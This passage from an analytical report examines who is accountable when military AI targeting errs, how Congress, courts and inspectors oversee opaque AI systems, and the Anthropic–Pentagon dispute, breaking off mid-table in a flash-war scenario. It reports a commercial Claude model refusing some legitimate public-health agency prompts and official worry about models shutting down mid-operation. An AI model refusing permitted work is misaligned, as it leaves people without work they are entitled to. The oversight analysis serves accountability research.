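The effect on investigations is easier to see. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from the use of 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Airwars has recorded hundreds of alleged incidents in Iran. Many may turn out to be wrong or to involve Israeli weapons, but one investigation can't establish which. Cooper also said that the United States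 had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Without a way to corroborate reports, auditors can't count wrong strikes, and no error threshold would ever trigger a targeting system's suspension.

The centre's nine remaining staff have developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. It could help a small staff produce more assessments, but the reported result doesn't measure their accuracy. A faster assessment based on a 2019 map would still miss a school built in 2020.

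In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. S. 4682 would instead create a civilian harm office under the secretary of defense, required to coordinate investigations and report to Congress. Either plan would give Central Command more people to check for mistakes by its software and officers, provided they can see the targeting records. Officials told The Intercept that the centre's present staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

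## Holding people responsible for what a system did

Investigators may establish exactly what a system did and still find that nobody broke the law. In an invented case, an army launches the radar-hunting drone from the earlier example. The drone is allowed to fire two missiles within a 10 km by 10 km area between 14:00 and 16:00. Testers have run 3,000 trials without an error, lawyers have cleared the drone and senior officials have approved it. The commander has checked the list of protected sites. But nine days earlier a clinic moved into an empty farm building, and its staff parked a generator lorry with a satellite dish outside. The drone classifies the lorry as a radar and destroys it, killing 11 patients and staff. Enemy jamming has cut the radio link, so the operator doesn't learn of the strike until an hour later.

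The drone kept to all its limits, and nobody intended or foresaw the deaths.

### Who the law would hold responsible

To convict the operator of a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to show wilful action. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that this usually means acting intentionally or recklessly, where recklessness means accepting that the harm may happen without being certain of it. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires "intent and knowledge". *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) reports that the court's judges have read this as virtual certainty that the harm will follow. The operator expected the drone to hit radars, so neither test is met. An American operator could also be court-martialled for dereliction of duty, which requires only negligence, but this operator followed the rules and had no way to stop the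 missile.

The commander would be directly guilty of a war crime only if they ordered an unlawful attack or used the weapon recklessly. Crootof's example of recklessness is sending into a city a weapon that can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. This commander sent a well-tested weapon into farmland. Investigators might still ask whether a fresh aerial photograph would have shown the clinic. If the commander could feasibly have obtained one, failing to do so may have breached the law of war, but Spadaro points out that such a breach is not a crime under international law and can only make the state responsible.

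The official who approved fielding the system faces the same test of intent or recklessness but is less likely to meet it, because that official acted months earlier and didn't choose any target. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta's suggestion that reviewers who seriously neglect the legal review of a new weapon could be criminally liable. In the clinic case, the reviewers did the review. US law also shields federal officials from most personal lawsuits over their work.

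The supplier's engineers would be criminally liable only if they wilfully contributed to a crime. Spadaro adds that a prosecutor would have to link their work, which may predate the war, to both the conflict and the strike. A civil claim needs less proof of fault, but American courts protect arms makers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. After USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped make the Aegis system. A federal appeals court ruled against the families in 1992 because the law bars claims arising from combat in wartime. The families in the clinic case would probably lose for the same reason.

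A state is responsible when an act counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of its armed forces count as its own even if no soldier committed a crime, so the clinic case easily meets the first condition. Whether there was a breach depends on the precautions the army took. Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks the rule against attacking civilians. The state is therefore the most likely of the five to be responsible, but not certain to be, and the families may find no court that will hear a claim against it.

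Changing a single fact could produce a different answer.

| Different fact | Who might then be responsible |
|---|---|
| The operator saw a red cross on the screen and had time to stop the attack | The operator |
| The commander sent the drone into a crowded town, knowing that it couldn't tell radars from lorries there | The commander |
| The official knew that the drone often mistook lorries for radars, and approved it with no fix or warning | The official |
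| The supplier knew this and concealed it | The supplier |
| The army never checked its list of protected sites | The state, and perhaps the officers who skipped the check |

Real cases may often resemble these variations more than the original story. At Minab, for example, officials reportedly passed over repeated alerts about old intelligence. If that account is right, investigators can examine a decision made by identifiable people, however much software was involved.

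### Why command responsibility fits badly

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that the commander had subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them (Justice in Conflict, *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, 2025).

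The word "subordinate" fits a drone poorly. Spadaro notes that courts judge a commander's control by factors such as the power to give orders, promote, discipline and refer cases to prosecutors. A commander can switch a drone off but can't discipline it or refer it for prosecution. The commander can also be held responsible only if there was a crime to prevent or punish. In the clinic case there was no crime, because the drone can't intend anything and the operator intended no harm to civilians.

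Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) take the opposite view in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. As Spadaro summarises their argument, a commander who can withdraw a weapon and limit where and when it operates controls it much as he controls soldiers. They hold that the prohibited act is enough, even if nobody had a guilty mind. Spadaro replies that commanders can withdraw and limit any weapon, yet nobody calls an ordinary missile a subordinate. Her reading seems closer to the treaty, which uses the words "forces" and "crimes". Buchan and Tsagourias's reading would also expose a careful commander to prison for an error nobody could have predicted.

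The doctrine still applies to the people around the machine. Spadaro derives several duties from it, including training operators in how the system can malfunction and getting reports on what it has attacked. The first strike on a clinic may not make anyone criminally liable, but it puts the operator and the commander on notice. If they launch the same drone the next morning without finding out what went wrong, and it hits another clinic's lorry, they can no longer say they had no reason to expect it. The commander may have to stop using the drone until engineers fix it.

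Machine speed makes this a weaker protection. A faulty cyber agent could isolate hundreds of computers before its operators received any warning. Reports of near misses could give commanders notice before anyone is hurt. Commanders might then be tempted not to read them, but avoiding bad news is a weak defense under the ICC's "should have known" standard.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that learns from experience acts on rules that its makers never wrote and its operators don't know. If neither group can control the machine, it would be unfair to blame either for what it does, which leaves a responsibility gap.

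In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would make some bad choices, the commander doesn't control those choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worried more that the wrong person would be blamed than that nobody would be. She studied accidents involving automation and found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bo quotes her as saying that in aviation, control shifted to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot. Crootof recounts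 one of her cases, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. The stall alarm had gone silent when the stall became too severe for it to register, and sounded again each time the pilot began to correct the stall.

Matthias and Elish could both be right about the same strike. A court might acquit everyone in the clinic case, and the army might still end the operator's career because the operator's name is on the log.

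One reply to Matthias is that people remain responsible for the decision to deploy. They can't predict which site the drone will hit by mistake, but they can predict that it will make mistakes. If it is wrong in one attack in 1,000, the chance of at least one wrong attack in n attacks is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance of at least one mistaken strike is 0.2 per cent for the commander's two missiles, and 99.3 per cent for an official who approves a fleet that will make 5,000 attacks. The official never hears of the clinic, but is almost certainly approving some strike like it. A court would be unlikely to treat this near-certainty as intent, since any weapon will hit the wrong thing if an army uses it often enough. Morally, though, the calculation shifts responsibility from the operator towards the official, who had months to decide whether the error rate was acceptable.

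The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a different reply, which Bo sets out and disputes. Heller argues that soldiers also make honest mistakes that are not crimes, so autonomous weapons matter here only if they leave a larger gap in responsibility than soldiers do. An attack that did not involve AI supports part of his argument. In 2015, a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had meant to hit a different building that held insurgents, according to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016). The military disciplined 16 people administratively and brought no criminal charges.

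Bo accepts that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare the two gaps, because militaries lack statistics on human targeting errors and the software's errors and the operators' errors affect each other. That is a fair objection to Heller's claim that machines will narrow the gap, but it also makes it hard to show that they widen it. Bo had no court cases to draw on either, since she knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with AI targeting when she wrote in 2025.

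Courts could narrow the gap by punishing recklessness more consistently. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds that several international courts have accepted recklessness as criminal intent, which would cover some of the strikes that militaries call mistakes. Bo expects AI to push the law in this direction, with more attention to which risks people could foresee and whether they failed to supervise. Punishing recklessness would cover the official who knew about the lorries, but not the people in the original clinic case. Treating ordinary negligence as a war crime would cover more people, but Crootof opposes it. She thinks only those who acted intentionally or recklessly should be war criminals, and would rather make the state pay.

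### A designated commander and a signed risk

Under the HALO Act, the Pentagon would identify in advance a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements. That commander would be accountable under military and international law, however much AI contributed to the choice of target, and would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force.

The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. In the war with Iran, that could have been the head of Central Command. If the bill had covered all 13,000 targets of the first 38 days, he would have had about four minutes for each, even if he never slept. He could approve whole classes of engagement instead, but then his judgement would be far removed from any particular strike. The word "administrative"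 also causes difficulty, because one officer may run the operation while another is responsible for the unit's training and equipment. It would be better to designate the most junior officer who has the authority to cancel the mission and the time to think about it.

The bill creates no new offence and contains no penalty. In the clinic case it would name the commander, who would still be innocent under the tests of intent and recklessness. It would stop officers from blaming the computer or each other and give investigators someone to question on the first day.

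The approving official could sign for the risk. US military engineers already have a model in MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard under which an official must formally accept any hazard that the designers can't remove. The greater the risk, the more senior the official. The HALO Act would have three senior officials jointly verify that a weapon meets its requirements, but does not ask them to state what risk remains. For the clinic's drone, an acceptance form could contain the following:

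- a failure rate of up to one in 1,000, based on 3,000 clean trials
- 5,000 planned attacks, and therefore up to five wrong ones
- no trials near civilian vehicles with dishes
- permission to use the drone only where recent images show no such vehicles

The signature would be evidence of what the official knew, which is often the hardest part of recklessness to prove. It would also give officials an incentive to know as little as possible, so the testers should write the list, and the official should also have to answer for gaps that a competent test would have exposed. Writing the list might do more good than the signature, because someone who had to write "no trials near civilian vehicles with dishes" might well have asked for them.

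### Written procedures for ninety seconds

Operators and commanders also need to know what standard investigators will hold them to. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, says that Australia has published no such standard for strikes that AI recommends. In the article's hypothetical example, an ally's model recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian commander has to make up a procedure on the spot, with 90 seconds to decide and 30 seconds for the legal officer to advise.

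The article offers five draft procedures for units to adapt.

| Procedure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Call and response | The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one |
| Bias flag | Someone marks a recommendation if the training data is suspect or the model has just changed, which triggers more paperwork and a later review |
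| Second pair of eyes | Another officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk |
| Legal script | The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows a lawful target |
| Review trigger | The unit records the model, its confidence and the checks made, and sends the record up for review |

The legal script is the most useful of these because its question about independent evidence addresses the main weakness of human review. But asking five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each question and its answer, and the call and response and the second officer have to fit into the same 90 seconds. A unit that tried to ask all five questions would probably end up reciting them. It could do much of the work before the recommendation arrives, such as checking the model and the source of its data at the start of the shift, and use the 90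 seconds for the evidence about the target.

Written procedures also make responsibility fairer. If a commander skipped the question about independent evidence, an investigator can point to that specific lapse. An operator who followed the procedure has a defence against becoming Elish's crumple zone. The drafts come from a single article, whose last advice to commanders is that they can say no. The drafts are suggestions, not Australian policy, and no one has reported a trial of them.

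### Paying without proof of fault

Crootof proposes "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim compensation. A state would be liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, and she argues for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. She draws on the Industrial Revolution, when machines unintentionally injured many people and courts developed tort law in response. Tort law suits valuable but dangerous activities because it makes those who benefit pay for the damage without banning the activity.

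The clinic's families would then need to show only that the army's drone had wrongly hit the clinic, not who was careless. They would still need evidence of whose weapon it was. Present US law would give them little help, because the Foreign Claims Act, which lets the military compensate foreigners for damage, excludes combat. Voluntary payments vary widely. After Kunduz, the United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed on the airliner, or about $249,000 each, without admitting liability.

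Payments for deaths could change conduct only if they are large enough. Suppose taking fresh aerial photographs before each mission costs $1 million a year. At $6,000 a death, the photographs would pay for themselves only if they prevented about four disasters the size of Kunduz every year. At $249,000, preventing one every ten years would be enough. But even at the higher amount, the unit that skips the photographs won't notice the cost if the money comes from the national treasury, so the payments should come out of the budget of the weapons programme or the command responsible.

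A rich state might come to treat compensation for civilian deaths as a routine expense, so payment should accompany an investigation and never replace it. The larger obstacle is political, because states have shown little interest in international tort law, as Crootof concedes. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have taken effect.

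### Does naming someone change what they do?

Naming a person as responsible for a system may make that person more careful, or it may only determine who gets punished. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Castro, 2026) raises the problem of a "moral buffer" that autonomous weapons create between people and the results of their decisions. If operators don't feel responsible for those results, naming them may not make them more careful.

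In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured this feeling in an experiment with 274 people. Each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Each video then stopped, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last round every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were.

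People with only one available action felt less responsible than all the others. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so having even two options seems to preserve the feeling of responsibility. Ratings of the developer did not differ between the groups. The paper is inconsistent about whether ratings of the AI did. Its abstract reports no difference, but its results section reports one between the groups with one and six actions.

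Restricting people to one action also made them faster and more accurate, because in the first nine rounds the AI always left the right answer available. An agency that wants the best average result has a reason to remove the choice that makes people feel responsible. Participants in the one-action group could still refuse, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. A targeting screen that shows one nominated target and an "approve" button closely resembles this setup. But the participants were members of the public flying an imaginary drone, and an officer who can expect an inquiry may feel differently. The experiment also measured feelings after a crash, and did not test whether people who feel responsible check more carefully.

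Older research on automation comes closer to that question, but its results are mixed. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors from trusting automation when experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But a 1998 study of airline pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful anyway, so the finding doesn't show that an employer can create a feeling of accountability with a rule.

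Naming people also does little about faults that they can't correct. Hathaway and Khan drew on the US military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that errors recurred and that the military did too little to learn from them. They argue that punishing more individuals won't fix faulty systems, and that enforcing the state's legal duty to correct them would be more effective. At Kunduz, disciplining 16 people did not by itself fix whatever had allowed so many errors.

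It therefore makes sense to hold each person responsible for a choice they can actually make. The official can answer for the failure rate they accepted, the commander for where and when the system was used, and the operator for how they acted on the information and time they had. Each needs to know this before the mission, because assigning responsibility afterwards can't make anyone more careful during it.

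An operator who reports that a drone nearly fired at a lorry needs the kind of protection pilots have when they report their own mistakes. But a commander who reads that report and launches the drone again without changing it should have to explain why.

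## Oversight from outside the agency

A commander who launches a faulty drone a second time usually has to explain the decision to a superior in the same service, who may want the programme to succeed as much as the commander does. Congress, courts and inspectors have less reason to protect the programme, but they know much less about it.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, calls this problem the "double black box". The outer box is secrecy, which hides what an agency does from the public and from most of the government. The inner box is the AI system, whose workings even the agency's officials can't fully follow. A senator with every security clearance could learn what the agency is doing and still find nobody who can explain how the AI system works.

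*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes how opaque algorithms affect legal advice inside an agency. A lawyer can ask a human planner why a house is on the target list, but may be unable to find out which factors an algorithm weighed or whether a contractor trained it on data that the government had collected unlawfully. Power shifts to the engineers, who decide which outcomes the system should favour and may have no legal training. Senior officials are often poorly placed to question them. Many admitted to the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

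Deeks also expects "double unaccountability". After a secret drone strike, outsiders may not know whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. AI adds a dispute over whether the operator, the agency or the supplier caused a mistake. Volvo avoided a similar dispute by accepting responsibility in advance for accidents resulting from the use of its self-driving cars. If an agency did the same, outsiders would at least know whom to question.

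The opacity of the AI itself, the "inner box", is less of an obstacle to oversight than the image suggests. Overseers don't need to understand a neural network to ask how many targets reviewers rejected last month, how old the images were, or whether anyone tested the version now in use. The answers are in the agency's records, if it keeps them, so secrecy and poor record-keeping will often hinder overseers more than the difficulty of understanding the network.

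### What each outsider can see

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and the reports the law requires | Change the law, withhold money, summon officials | Few technical staff, and reliance on the agency's own account |
| Inspectors general | Internal records and staff | Investigate, recommend and often publish | Cannot order a change |
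| Ordinary courts | Whatever the parties put in evidence | Order the government to stop | Somebody must know of the harm and be able to sue |
| Surveillance court | Applications and compliance reports | Refuse surveillance or attach conditions | Covers only certain surveillance |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism programmes | Advise and publish | Has no power to stop a programme |
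| Suppliers | The model's design and their own tests | Warn the agency, or refuse to sell | May not see how the agency uses the model |

Inspectors general have the most direct access to the system, because they can read internal files without waiting for a lawsuit or a hearing. But officials can reject their advice, as the under secretary for policy did with the recommendation on civilian harm. The defence secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating matters that involve operational plans or intelligence, but must then tell Congress why. In January 2025 President Trump removed that inspector general and more than a dozen others.

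The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can assess whether a secret programme is worth having. In 2014 it studied the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It could usefully assess an AI system that flags suspects in the same way. But the president removed three of its members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

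### The telephone records case of 2009

That telephone programme, which involved no modern AI, had already shown how an agency can mislead its overseer because it doesn't understand its own system. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, collected records of who had called whom, when and for how long. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side, allowed this on the condition that analysts search the records only for numbers they had reasonable, articulable grounds to link to terrorism.

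In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers at an NSA briefing asked about an "alert list" of phone numbers that the agency automatically compared with each day's new records. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (11 per cent) had passed the suspicion test, although the NSA had been telling the court since 2006 that all of them had.

Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, explained the error that February in a sworn declaration, which the government declassified in 2013. He wrote that the people who reviewed the reports to the court had never fully understood what the others meant by the terms in those reports. He also wrote that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture. The lawyers knew the rule and the engineers knew their own parts of the software, but nobody had compared the whole system with the rule.

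On 2 March Judge Reggie Walton found that the NSA had broken the suspicion rule so often that the rule had never worked effectively. He let the agency go on collecting records but took away its power to decide which numbers to search. The NSA then had to ask the court to approve searches case by case, except when a life was in imminent danger. To get the power back, it had to finish an end-to-end review of the system and report the results under oath. The court returned the power in September.

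Walton didn't need to understand the software himself, because he made the agency's freedom to act depend on the agency understanding it. No court could approve a cyber agent's actions one by one if the agent takes 100 a second, but after a fault, an overseer could confine the agent to the agency's own network until engineers had explained what went wrong.

However, the court had missed the problem for more than two years because it relied on the NSA's descriptions, and it discovered it only because some lawyers asked the right question. Deeks, who mentions a similar misrepresentation made to the same court, expects such errors to become common with neural networks. An overseer of a fast system therefore needs someone who can run the software and compare its behaviour with the agency's description.

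### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Britain comes closer to providing this. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who oversees surveillance and hacking by the intelligence services, the police and other public bodies. For the most intrusive warrants, a minister's decision normally takes effect only after one of the commissioner's fellow judges approves it, an arrangement known as the double lock. In urgent cases, the judge reviews the warrant afterward, within three working days. The commissioner's inspectors visit the agencies, and a panel of technical experts advises on changing technology. Agencies must also report their own serious errors.

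The double lock did not prevent a failure much like the NSA's. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it had lost proper control of data collected under warrants, including over how long it kept the data. Ministers and judges had been approving warrants assuming that MI5 handled the results lawfully. The commissioner sent in inspectors and scrutinized later applications more closely. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services ruled that MI5 had been breaking the law since late 2014.

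Inspection matters more for fast systems, since one warrant may cover thousands of actions. The judge who approves the warrant learns what the agency intends to do, but an inspector can find out what its computers actually do, which could show whether an AI agent stayed within the warrant. The commissioner doesn't review the choice of targets for military strikes, however, so a British equivalent of Maven would mostly escape this scrutiny.

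### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has added reporting requirements for autonomous weapons almost every year, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. The law on cyber operations is older.

| Trigger | What Congress receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| A waiver of Directive 3000.09's senior reviews | An unclassified notice with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, plus a classified annex if needed | Within 30 days |
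| A change to the directive | A briefing on what changed and why | Within 30 days |
| Approval or deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | A report, which includes weapons that received waivers | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| A sensitive military cyber operation | A written notice | Within 48 hours |

If the Pentagon predicts that a waiver will last six months and then keeps it for three years, it does not have to send a second notice. Basumallik and colleagues would require one whenever a waiver lasts longer than predicted, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date.

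The cyber rule was written for separate operations that people plan. It covers operations meant to have effects in countries where US forces are not openly fighting, if officials rate risks such as side effects, retaliation or discovery as medium or high. An AI agent could take thousands of actions that are each rated low-risk. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of disrupting a hospital, 5,000 actions have a 39 per cent chance of disrupting at least one. Officials could rate the agent's whole mission instead, but the rule doesn't say how to count automated actions. The rule also doesn't cover an agent that works only on the Pentagon's own networks, even if the agent can shut down a military hospital.

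### Reporting changes in a system's authority

A separate notice for every automated action would be useless, because a fast agent could generate millions a day. Congress could instead require one notice for each class of action, defined by the operating limits in the commander's authorisation, and another whenever the agency gives the system more authority. For example, the Pentagon would have to report any of these changes:

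- the system may now act without a person's approval, where it used to wait for one
- it may take a new type of action, such as disrupting a server instead of blocking its traffic
- it may act on new kinds of target, or on somebody else's network
- its cap on actions or its permitted duration has risen by half or more
- a new model has replaced the one that testers examined

An agency could avoid the fourth trigger by raising a cap 40 per cent four times, which would nearly quadruple it. If Congress measured each rise from the last level reported to it, the second step would require a notice, because the cap would then be 96 per cent above that level.

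If the Pentagon had 50 such authorisations and changed each three times a year, the committees would receive about three notices a week, which their staff could read. The quarterly briefings they already get on cyber operations could add, for each class, the number of actions, the errors auditors found, the automatic stops and the near misses. The same rule could cover Maven, so that a headquarters would report when its software began sending fire orders straight to artillery units, even though a person still approved each strike.

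Agencies might respond by writing the first authorisation so broadly that they never need to change it. A committee could refuse to fund a system with such an authorisation, but only if somebody there reads the authorisation. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, and Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it existed. They were encouraged that one senator, Jim Banks, had written to request a briefing. They think sustained interest from even one or a few members can keep a subject among the Pentagon's priorities.

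### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep its own limits on military use of its AI model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

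On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or might invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

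The Pentagon argues that the elected government decides how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said the company's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits, which nobody could do with a missile ten seconds away. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

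Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do in surveillance. For instance, software could piece together scattered records about millions of people, which no team of analysts would have time to do. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It saw the designations as punishment for its public views.

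Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco largely agreed on 27 August. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about a contract, saying "we are very close here". She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

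On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and took seriously the risk of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. A model's opacity usually makes an agency harder to oversee, but here it also gave judges a reason to defer to the agency.

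The war with Iran was another reason. In April, the same court refused to suspend the designation after weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

For now, the San Francisco ruling has set aside one designation, the government-wide ban, and the order to contractors, while the Washington ruling keeps Anthropic out of military contracts. The government's appeal in the San Francisco case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands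 (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

### Can a supplier be an overseer?

A supplier that warns an agency about what its model can't do reliably gives it information any overseer would want. Aircraft makers publish speed and altitude limits for the same reason. An agency that proceeds despite such a warning should have to record why.

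A contractual ban on a lawful use is harder to defend as oversight. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and can't remove them, and a rival company can accept terms that Anthropic refuses. Anthropic's ban was also a weak check in practice because, according to Lin's ruling, the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce its terms technically, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic would learn of a breach only if somebody told it, which fits Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's role at Minab.

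Allowing "all lawful uses" gives a lot of power to the agency's own lawyers, who work in secret and often apply laws older than the technology. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "lawful" doesn't exclude them. Where Congress hasn't legislated, a company's refusal may be one of the few limits the public hears about. Anthropic's refusal was a legitimate choice for a seller and a useful public warning, but it could not replace an overseer with a public mandate and access to the records.

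The lack of a remote switch doesn't fully address the Pentagon's worry about losing a tool in mid-operation. A model can refuse a request because of its training, without anyone intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon can guard against this by testing for refusals before it fields a model and by keeping a second model ready.

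The White House memorandum NSPM-11 bans shutdowns by suppliers and directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the contract provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress or an inspector general.

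CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes NSPM-11 as an attempt to manage the agencies' dependence on technology they don't own. That aim is reasonable, but a company that could lose its contracts over a "pattern of conduct" may hesitate to report that its product is failing. A protected channel for companies to report such failures to an inspector general would help.

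Congress now also has more difficulty getting evidence from suppliers. On 20 November the president ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. They must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. A committee can still question Palantir or Anthropic, but the agency it is investigating will know about the questions and may influence the answers.

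Congress could settle the two disputed limits itself. The Senate's June draft of the defence bill would bar lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment and forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The draft would protect more people than NSPM-11, which refers to the privacy of "American citizens". As EPIC points out, constitutional rights also cover noncitizens in the country. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an online account of the July hearing, says the pending defence legislation would also stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

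A law would apply no matter which company supplied the model, but someone would still have to check that the agency obeyed it. The version of Claude for national security users already records a risk score for prompts, which Anthropic can't see. An inspector general could sample the highest-scoring prompts each month and find out what the operators did with the answers.

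## Norms between states

An American inspector general can review a sample of an American system's actions, but has no access to the foreign system it may interact with in a crisis. Together, the two systems could start the kind of "flash war" that Tshilidzi Marwala imagines.

### How two working systems can start a crisis

In an invented example, states A and B both patrol a strait with drones. Each state's software keeps 1.2 drones in the air for every one it counts on the other side, and takes 30 seconds to respond. If B's system counts more than 60 hostile drones, it switches on the targeting radars of B's coastal missile batteries. A has a cyber agent with standing authority to disable any radar that targets its aircraft.

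| Minutes and seconds | What happens | A's drones | B's drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A navigation fault takes one of A's drones across the boundary | 10 | 0 |
| 0:30 | B's system classifies this as a probe and responds | 10 | 12 |
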